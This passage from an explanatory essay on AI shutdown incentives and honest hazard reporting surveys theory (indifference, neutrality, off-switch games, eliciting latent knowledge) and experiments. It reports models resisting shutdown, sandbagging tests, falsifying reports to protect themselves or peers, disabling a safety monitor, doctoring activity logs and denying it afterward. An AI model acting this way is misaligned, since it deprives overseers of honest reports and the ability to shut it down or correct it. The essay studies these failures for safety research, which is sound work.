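| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown.

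The plant agent can compare its reports in the same way. If the operator shuts it down, it gets the shutdown payoff c after either report. If it keeps running, it gets 10 after an honest report and 9 after a lie. Honesty is never worse and sometimes better, so a neutral agent is honest at any value of c.

Neutrality also makes small deterrents much more effective. In the earlier example, an agent with c at 5 would conceal lead unless the penalty for lying exceeded about 4.4. For a neutral agent, any penalty above zero is enough if it has no other reason to lie. Thornley argues that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would help with a neutral agent, and the same reasoning applies to lying.

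The result depends on resistance to shutdown using up resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley argues that it almost always does, whether in time, energy or computing power. This is plausible for an agent that copies itself to another server or blocks access to its power supply, but much less plausible for one that writes a false sentence in a report. If lying takes no more resources than telling the truth, a neutral agent has no preference between the two reports and may choose between them at random. If explaining the lead takes longer than writing "no hazard", the agent will reliably choose the all-clear, because it uses fewer resources at every trajectory length.

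Thornley discusses a similar exception, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient place. The remedy there is several shutdown buttons, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. Extra buttons wouldn't help the plant's operator, who already has a working button but doesn't know there is a reason to press it.

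### Shutdown as a deterrent

A neutral agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will add another $100 either way. The chance of an early shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it earns the money legally, so stealing brings in $3 on average and earning legally brings in $100. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down early, and $102 rather than $101 if it is not.

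The operator can't deter a neutral agent from lying about hazards by threatening to shut it down. If the agent gains anything by misreporting, it will misreport even when the operator will almost certainly find out and switch it off. Other penalties, such as a deduction from its score, would still work.

Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down and then retrain it. If they teach it to dislike theft, so that stealing is worth nothing to it, it will choose honest work. They can repeat this for each new kind of bad behavior. This is an advantage over an agent that fights back, but somebody has to notice the behavior first. Stolen money shows up in a bank account, but lead that the agent leaves out of its report may go unnoticed until people in the town are ill.

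Neutral agents can also manage the news. Thornley describes an agent that will earn $0 or $3 in its last period, depending on a coin toss, and is likely to be shut down early only if it could earn the $3. It can build a robot in advance to resist shutdown in that case. The robot raises the agent's average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves its earnings in a short life unchanged, so a neutral agent builds it.

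Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself to resisting before the news arrives, because afterwards resisting would no longer be worthwhile. Commitments usually take some resources, and if the robot costs $1, the agent in the example does better without it. The cheapest way to build the robot will also tend to be visible. This seems right for robots, but a script that changes what goes into a weekly report takes almost no resources. An operator who inspected the agent's files might still find it.

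### Other reasons to misreport

A hazard report can affect more than whether the agent keeps running. Suppose that when the operator learns about lead and leaves the agent on, they also order a gentler dosing schedule that uses more expensive chemicals. Continued operation is then worth 8 to the agent if it reports honestly and 9 if it conceals the lead. Shutdown is worth c either way. A neutral agent compares 8 with 9 for continued operation and c with c for shutdown, so it conceals the lead.

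All three agents would lie to protect the cheap schedule, because neither kind of indifference removes the incentive. With the correcting term, the agent expects 8 from an honest report and 9 from a false one. The normal job still has those same values when the operator's decision is fixed by hand.

An agent may also raise false alarms for similar reasons. If the town responds to reports of lead by replacing old pipes, and new pipes make the water easier to treat, the agent may report lead in a clean week to get them. An agent that people trained by scoring its reports may also have learned to write what they like to read, whether or not it expects any report to get it shut down.

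The test for existence-sensitivity would also miss these lies, because an agent protecting its dosing schedule would conceal the lead whether or not it expected an honest report to end its operation. The test would correctly show that the agent's expectations about shutdown made no difference, but the operator would still have a false report. The operator needs a way to detect false reports whatever the agent's motive.

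### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Indifference and neutrality are both about what the agent wants. Carey and Everitt start from the other end, and ask how an agent has to behave for a person to stay in control of it. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the human asks, and so do any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: it makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue is expected to do more harm than stopping it, given the information the human has.
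- Caution: shutting it down would not, on average, leave the human below a neutral level of well-being.

Without the last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by letting the plant's manual controls rust until the town depended on the agent for water. A vigilant operator would then have no reason to switch it off, however badly it behaved.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent is never harmful on average. The vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would be acceptable.

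Vigilance is the condition that depends on hazard reports, and it is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose that running the agent is worth 1 to the town in a clean week and −100 in a week with lead, that shutdown is worth 0, and that there is lead one week a year. The agent always conceals it, so the operator sees 52 identical all-clears. The average value of continuing is

(51 × 1 − 100) / 52 ≈ −0.94

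A vigilant operator would therefore have to keep the agent off all year, and the town would get nothing from it. An operator who trusted the reports and left it running would not be vigilant, because the definition depends on the agent's actual policy, not on what the operator believes about it.

If a week with lead were valued at only −30, continuing would be worth about 0.40 on average. The operator could leave the agent on all year and still count as vigilant. The agent would also count as beneficial, even though lead would reach the taps every year.

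Now suppose the operator could find out each week what the agent believed about lead, and the agent was always right. They would shut it down in the one bad week and run it in the other 51, which is worth about 0.98 per week whether the lead does 30 or 100 units of harm. Carey and Everitt point out more generally that a human who knows more about what the agent will do can be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. Eliciting the agent's knowledge would offer the operator this benefit, whatever the agent's attitude to shutdown.

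The definition protects against concealment much better than against false alarms. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent could falsely report lead every week, obey every request to stop, and remain shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that such an agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant, if it did enough good to make up for it. Elicitation would help here too, because an operator who knew the agent believed the water was clean could ignore the alarm.

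Meeting the definition is hard. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent sometimes leaves the human less than vigilant, then under some set of human values, the human would have done better to shut it down at the start. The guarantee therefore requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short in some cases. They offer an algorithm that has the agent do its job subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, but checking vigilance requires knowing what the human values, and developers who could write that down could have the agent pursue it directly. As more practical aids to vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training agents to spell out the consequences of their plans, using indifference to discourage lying, and detecting lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

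### An agent that wants what the operator wants

An agent that shared the operator's goals would seem to avoid most of these problems. It would want the town to have clean water, and it would want to be shut down if it was poisoning people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot of this kind, which wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

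Suppose the plant agent is considering a higher dose of chlorine. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 to the town and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10 because people would hate the taste. The operator knows which value is correct.

- If it goes ahead at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the operator only allows the change when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

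Waiting is best whenever the human is rational, because a rational human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Waiting therefore replaces every bad outcome with a payoff of zero and keeps every good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never has a reason to disable its off switch. As long as it thinks the action could turn out well or badly, it has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

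A robot's reason to let a human switch it off gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain about what the human wants, or as the human becomes less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If a robot is certain about what the human wants, waiting for the human's decision is its best choice only if the human never makes a mistake.

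A well-meaning plant agent might therefore conceal lead because it thinks the operator would panic and cut off water to the hospital over a trace too small to hurt anyone. It might be right, but if it is wrong, its good intentions won't prevent the harm. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an agent trying to serve a human's goals manipulates the human, then corrects for how the manipulation changes what the human asks for. If it has the wrong idea of that change, the human gets −2/3 on average. An agent that follows the human's instructions without manipulating them gets them 2/3 whichever idea is correct.

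### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI still have exactly the same goal and the human is still perfectly rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has some code for the job that works on just one of the versions. Only the assistant knows whether it has legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

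| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system when run on it, while legacy code run on the newer system only fails to delete anything. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. With version 1.0, saying yes has an expected payoff of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so the human says no. With version 2.0, the expected payoff of saying yes is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so the human says yes. The overall expected payoff is 1.

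They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any request is about modern code, and says yes only on version 2.0. The four combinations are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, and the expected payoff is 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan, so the assistant bypasses the human in half of all cases even though the assistant is perfectly well-meaning and the human is perfectly rational.

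The human is better off on average, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. An assistant that maximizes the payoff by avoiding human control could then do damage that the payoff doesn't measure.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variation on the example, the computer might run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues explain that extra information makes new plans possible, and that the best of these may require the assistant to sometimes act without asking.

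Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues let each side send the other a message from a limited set before anyone acts. More messages never lower the payoff under the best plan, but in some games, giving the AI one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A hazard report with only a few boxes to tick is such a limited channel, and adding another box would not necessarily make the agent defer to the operator more often.

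Garber and colleagues prove that such games exist but leave open how often they arise in real life. Their model has only one round and assumes that asking the human carries no penalty. They expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice, but they see the odd results under such favorable conditions as a reason for care.

The problem disappears if the AI has enough messages to tell the human everything it has observed, because there is then always an optimal plan in which it leaves every decision to the human. In the file example, the assistant only has to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The human then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 and refuses the other combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The human could instead tell the assistant which version they have and let it decide, which has the same expected payoff but means giving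 up control.

All of this assumes that the human takes the AI's behavior into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving such a human more information can make the outcome worse, so an AI that shared their goals might have a reason to keep them less informed. An operator who read each plant report without wondering why the agent had sent it would be such a human.

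Full communication would also help the operator less than it helps the human in the game. In the game, the assistant passes on what it has observed, and a rational human can work out everything that follows. The plant's operator already has the agent's readings and still can't detect the lead from them. They also need the agent's conclusion, and a way to check that the conclusion in the report is the one the agent actually reached.

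## Evidence that current models misreport when shutdown is at stake

Operators need to check AI agents' conclusions because current language models do not always report them honestly. In experiments, models have resisted shutdown, given false accounts of their own work, and falsified reports used to decide whether an AI system keeps running. Only the falsified shutdown reports bear directly on the plant, because a model can resist shutdown without deceiving anyone and can lie for reasons unrelated to shutdown.

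### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, who treats this as the most comprehensive study of its kind, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

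Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt the work. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

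Palisade Research published earlier results from this experiment in 2025. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), using a similar setup and starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, which is stricter than Palisade's measure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied, out of 1,000 runs |
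|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of shutdown) | 7% |
| Same, with a warning that it must comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Same, stating that shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, adding that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini. In a further control, Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the original, unclear instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This result is the most informative because a model that aimed to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the work as during it. Gemini's chain of thought is also consistent with this, since when it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its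 progress.

A reader of the post objected that we would expect resistance to arise in just this way. The model infers that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and complies only because it ranks a clear instruction higher. One of the researchers answered that the results fit this narrow reasoning about a single task and are not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both could be right, but the narrow reasoning alone would be bad enough at the plant. The agent in the model with the shutdown button also avoids shutdown only because of the value of its job.

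Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from Schlatter's study that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe:

- The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

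These are good reasons for caution, although o3 and GPT-5 stopped resisting only after the researchers told them to comply. A more basic problem is that the models in this experiment were not reporting on anything, so even a strong aversion to shutdown would not show that they were willing to lie in a hazard report.

### False accounts of a model's own work

Models also misreport when nobody has mentioned shutdown. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents built on 11 models act when something blocks their task. The agents typically guessed results, used other sources in place of ones they couldn't reach, or made up files, without telling the user. Guo and colleagues compare this to employees who hide failures from their boss. Telling the agents not to do this reduced it only a little.

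In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests in which it asked models to find hidden "flags" in computer systems without breaking certain rules. Every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs per model (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they did not reliably report it, and called their behavior wrong less than half the time.

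Some of those answers may have been honest mistakes, since a model can admit what it did and sincerely think that the rules allowed it. AISI found that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, so reading it would not always show whether a model believed its answer.

Two incidents from 2026 are harder to explain as honest mistakes. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor during a routine coding job and then denied it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that, when challenged, altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless.

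Neither incident shows a shutdown motive. According to TechSpot, OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for its case and is investigating whether the agent was just too persistent or specifically tended to evade monitoring. The Mythos 5 incident happened during a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, was more worried because similar behavior has appeared in models from several developers with strong financial reasons to prevent it.

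The plant agent is supposed to report on its own conduct, but these cases suggest that the operator can't find out what an agent did just by asking it.

### Falsifying the score that decides a shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive experiments on reports that decide whether an AI is shut down. The experiments tested whether a model would act to protect another AI agent, its "peer", from shutdown. The models learned only how earlier interactions with the peer had gone, and nobody told them to protect it.

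*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper from the same group, describes the six scenarios in detail. In two of them, the model's report decides what happens to the peer:

- **Financial report.** The model reads a year of the peer's revenue and costs and gives it a grade from A to C. The figures show a loss, which calls for a C, and a C leads to shutdown.
- **Evaluation.** The model scores 20 of the peer's answers. The company will shut the peer down if its average falls below a threshold, which is 80 for factual questions. The answers are bad enough that an accurate average falls below it.

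A third scenario repeats the evaluation but also lets the model change the setting that controls shutdown. A fourth compares the model's scores when it believes the company is monitoring it with its scores when it believes nobody is. The last two test whether the model disobeys the company's instructions by copying the peer's weights off a server that is about to close.

The model reads in its memory that it has played a series of trust games with the peer, unrelated to the current task. A cooperative peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1.

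Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all eight showed both self-preservation and peer-preservation in some form. These behaviors included deliberately making errors in reports. Models protected even peers they recognized as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%.

The researchers gave the models a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it, and some models used it to write down why they were inflating the scores. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications there for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold. If the scratch pad reflects how the model reached its scores, Gemini misreported to prevent the peer's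 shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, which can obstruct the operator but does not hide the obstruction.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, covered five of the models with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer type. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with unchanged settings, possibly because Google had updated the model. Operators who rely on a hosted model could face the same problem, because a model that was honest in testing could change without notice.

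The replication also tested four models with the peer replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes it unlikely that they were showing solidarity with other AI systems. They may have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI.

In these scenarios, the model protects another AI system. The plant agent's morning report concerns its own shutdown, so the results apply only indirectly to that report. They apply more directly when an operator asks a second AI system to check the agent's reports, because the second system may give the agent a better score than it deserves if the two have worked well together.

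### When the model's own operation is at stake

*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment on four models, comparing their decisions about their own shutdown with and without a peer involved. GPT-4o showed self-preservation 1% of the time without a peer and 43% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% to 83%. A stable aversion to shutdown should have appeared in both conditions, so something about the added context must have changed how the models treated the decision. At least one model complied fully throughout.

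The closest match to the plant is an experiment in *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Four models each acted as a company's financial manager, reading the accounts each year and reporting the net profit to the board. The instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal and indicated that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made money in the first two years and lost money in the next three. Each model did the task five times.

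| Year | Company's true result | Faked reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2022 | Loss | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2023 | Loss | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2024 | Loss | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In the loss years, the models faked 31 of 60 reports, and in 23 cases they also overwrote the original accounts. When Lu and colleagues asked about this afterwards, every model except GLM-4.5 insisted that it had never changed the data, even when the researchers pointed to the evidence.

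This is concealment in the report's sense, because the models reported a profit after reading accounts that showed a loss, and they had calculated profits correctly in good years. It is less clear that they did it to avoid dismissal. A manager might also fake a profit in a bad year to please the board, so comparing good years with bad ones doesn't isolate the effect of the threat. That would require comparing the same loss years with and without the threat. Five runs per model are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

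*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the model's own stake. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better. The 23 models tested answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. This is almost the test for existence-sensitivity, because only the model's stake changes.

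Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model opposed the replacement when it was the system in use but supported the replacement when it was the newcomer. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did it in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. A model that answered at random would do it 25% of the time, so the lower rates don't mean much by themselves. But random answers would produce just as many reversals in the opposite direction, with the model arguing against itself in both roles, and those reversals were extremely rare.

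The models' reasons are more relevant to hazard reports than their votes. The models brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the newcomer. In effect, they reported hazards when a hazard would keep them running. The bias persisted in a version where the system in use was a known security risk that produced malicious code more often than its replacement. Across the six models tested on this version, the rate ranged from 30.8% to 78.4%.

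To find out which role distorts the answers, Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the two systems as an outsider. The answers the models gave as the newcomer usually agreed with those they gave as the outsider. In the most biased models, the answers given as the system in use agreed with the outsider answers weakly or not at all. So the distortion comes mainly from the role under threat, but a model that was merely playing a threatened employee would produce the same pattern.

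### False alarms

Most of these experiments could not have detected an agent that raises false alarms to get itself shut down, because an accurate report already led to shutdown. An exception is the profitable years in Lu and colleagues' experiment, when an agent that wanted to be dismissed could have falsely reported a loss. None did so in 40 reports, but nothing in the setup gave the agents a reason to want dismissal, and 40 reports are too few to rule out a rate of a few percent.

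When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger. Some of the challengers had lower scores than its own, and the researchers suggest that the model was excessively deferential. These results don't show that it wanted to stop, or that it would invent a fault to do so.

A direct test would need a clean plant where falsely reporting lead ends the agent's run, and a reason for the agent to want it to end, such as a penalty for each day of operation. It would also need a comparison in which the same false report has no effect, since a model might report lead because it is overcautious.

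### Telling a shutdown motive from other causes

Suppose researchers put lead into a simulated plant, and the agent detects it but reports none. To find out why, they could rerun the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | Likely cause if the agent now reports the lead |
|---|---|
| The report no longer affects whether the agent keeps running | A wish to avoid shutdown, for its own sake or to finish the task |
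| An equally good system will take over the work | Loyalty to the task |
| The instructions put accurate reports above everything else | Confusion about priorities |
| The threat of shutdown appears in routine paperwork, with no hint of drama | Role-play |

Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) describes a test in which models read that they would not be deployed, and would have some of their abilities removed, if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100% but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its chain of thought suggested that it was trying to do what the developers wanted, rather than to protect itself, as it might appear. The instructions began by saying that the developers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 concluded that they wanted it to score low enough to qualify.

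Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and moved the rule about high scores into a list of past changes to the document, making clear that it still applied. R1's rate of deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to 0%. They conclude that confusion fully explained the behavior. That may be too strong, because the rule was also less prominent in the new version and the models may have paid less attention to it. *Why did my model do that?*, a companion study, acknowledges that researchers can't always tell what else a change to the prompt has changed. The same study found that R1 deceived in one case to stay consistent with a past the researchers had constructed for it.

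The row about instructions has a similar weakness, because a model might really prefer to stay on and still obey a clear enough order. In Migliarini and colleagues' experiment, explicitly telling one version of Qwen3 to accept replacement reduced its biased answers from 76.6% to 32.1%, so confusion about priorities cannot easily explain all the biased answers. In a version that reasoned before answering, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%.

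Confusion also seems unlikely to explain some of the peer-preservation results. *Peer preservation in LLMs* examined what Kimi K2.5 wrote before it broke its instructions. In 99% of these cases, the model noted that its action conflicted with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

Role-play is harder to rule out in another experiment by Lu and colleagues, which gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas where the ethical choice might lead to shutdown. Each model gave two answers, one to show users and an "inner thought" to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of the answers meant for users and 92.7% of the hidden ones. But asking for a second, hidden answer probably encourages a model to give a different one. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single answer instead, the models chose the harmful option far less often than in their hidden answers (4.1%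 instead of 45.9% for Llama 3.1 8B).

Lu and colleagues also used a single-answer format to test what made the harmful choice more common. Telling Qwen3-8B that its mission came first, and that shutdown would make it useless, raised the rate from 8.2% to 46.4%. Reminding it of its benefits to society raised the rate only to 14.6%. The difference suggests that loyalty to the task was the cause, although the first message also described shutdown as becoming nothing, which might appeal to a wish to survive.

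A model may also behave differently because it infers that it might be in a test. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda warned Gemini in advance about shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89% of the remaining non-compliant runs. Such an inference can make a model look worse, if it treats resistance as the solution to a puzzle, or better. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3 that it was being evaluated reduced its bias in Migliarini and colleagues' test from 33.2% to 19.7%.

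All of these experiments depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. Lu and colleagues could recognize a faked profit because they had the original accounts, and Potter and colleagues an inflated score because they had chosen answers that should fail. The plant's operator has no measurement of lead to compare with the agent's report, so an agent could report honestly in every test that people can grade and still conceal the lead.

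## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

An agent may leave a hazard out of its report even if it has no motive to hide anything. If people train it by grading its answers, it may learn to say what they would believe instead of what it has worked out. Both kinds of answer are the same whenever people are right, so good grades don't show which kind it has learned to give. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault to explain the problem.

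### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and traps. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the equipment, so the system does it. It has two main parts:

- The predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
- The planner searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

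The best-looking video usually comes from a plan that stops the thief. But many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera films a picture of it. The planner might choose that plan because the predicted video would look perfect. This could happen without the predictor or the planner trying to fool the owner, since the predictor would have predicted the video correctly and the planner would have picked a video that people like.

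To predict the video correctly, though, the predictor must have inferred that something would happen to the camera. This is latent knowledge, because the owner can't see it in the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a third part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

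The owner could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would help, but a good enough planner might find a way around the cameras, and the researchers would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

At the water treatment plant, the sensor readings correspond to the camera and the dosing schedules to the plans. A schedule that dissolves lead from the pipes leaves every reading in its normal range, so it scores as well as a safe one.

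A separate reporter can avoid the direct incentive to lie about hazards that the agent has when it writes the morning report itself. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that one neural network can have several output parts, called heads, trained for different goals. In a chess network, for example, developers might reward one head when White wins and another when Black wins. If they reward the plant's reporter only for its answers, it gains nothing by keeping the agent running, though its answers can still be wrong.

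### Two reporters with the same grades

Developers can grade only the answers they can check. At the vault, they might let a weak AI run the equipment, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for answering correctly. They would then hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI makes plans nobody can follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would get perfect grades. A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond's position and report whether it is in the vault or in the robber's bag. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

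| What happens at the vault | What people would conclude | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries it past the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| The thief visibly tapes a photo over the lens and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| The thief takes it after replacing the video undetectably | It is there | No | Yes |

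The training data can include the cases in the first three rows, where the reporters agree. If people are the only source of labels, it can't include a correct label for the last row, because they would label it wrong. Such a mistake would favor the human simulator, which would copy it, and penalize the direct translator for answering correctly. With perfect labels, the two reporters score equally, and other features of the training decide which one the developers get.

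The human simulator can misreport without wishing to deceive. At the plant, it would leave out the lead because an operator looking at normal readings would conclude that the water was clean. An agent completely indifferent to shutdown could have a reporter like this and still pass the test for existence-sensitivity.

The human simulator could also raise false alarms. Suppose a meter breaks and its readings look like contamination to the operator, but the agent has worked out from other readings that the meter is at fault. The human simulator would still report contamination, because the operator would believe it. It can therefore fail to report real hazards or report false ones without any motive to avoid or trigger a shutdown.

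A reporter that simulated people would also be useless as a check on the planner, because any plan that fooled people would fool the reporter too. So the planner would again do well by finding tampering that people can't detect.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. The failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the question is about something concrete, the model understands it, and the answer is plainly wrong given what the model has worked out.

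Christiano and colleagues defend this demanding standard by arguing that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. Astral Codex Ten comments that many of the objections will seem speculative or nitpicky, and the researchers admit this. A method with a counterexample isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work on an actual plant agent.

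#### Better-informed evaluators

One idea is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated this observer would get a bad grade because its answer would contradict the operator's label.

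A reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked all hundred weaknesses, would get a perfect score. It would still fail if the AI found an attack based on physics that no person understands, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory through an unknown property of its transistors.

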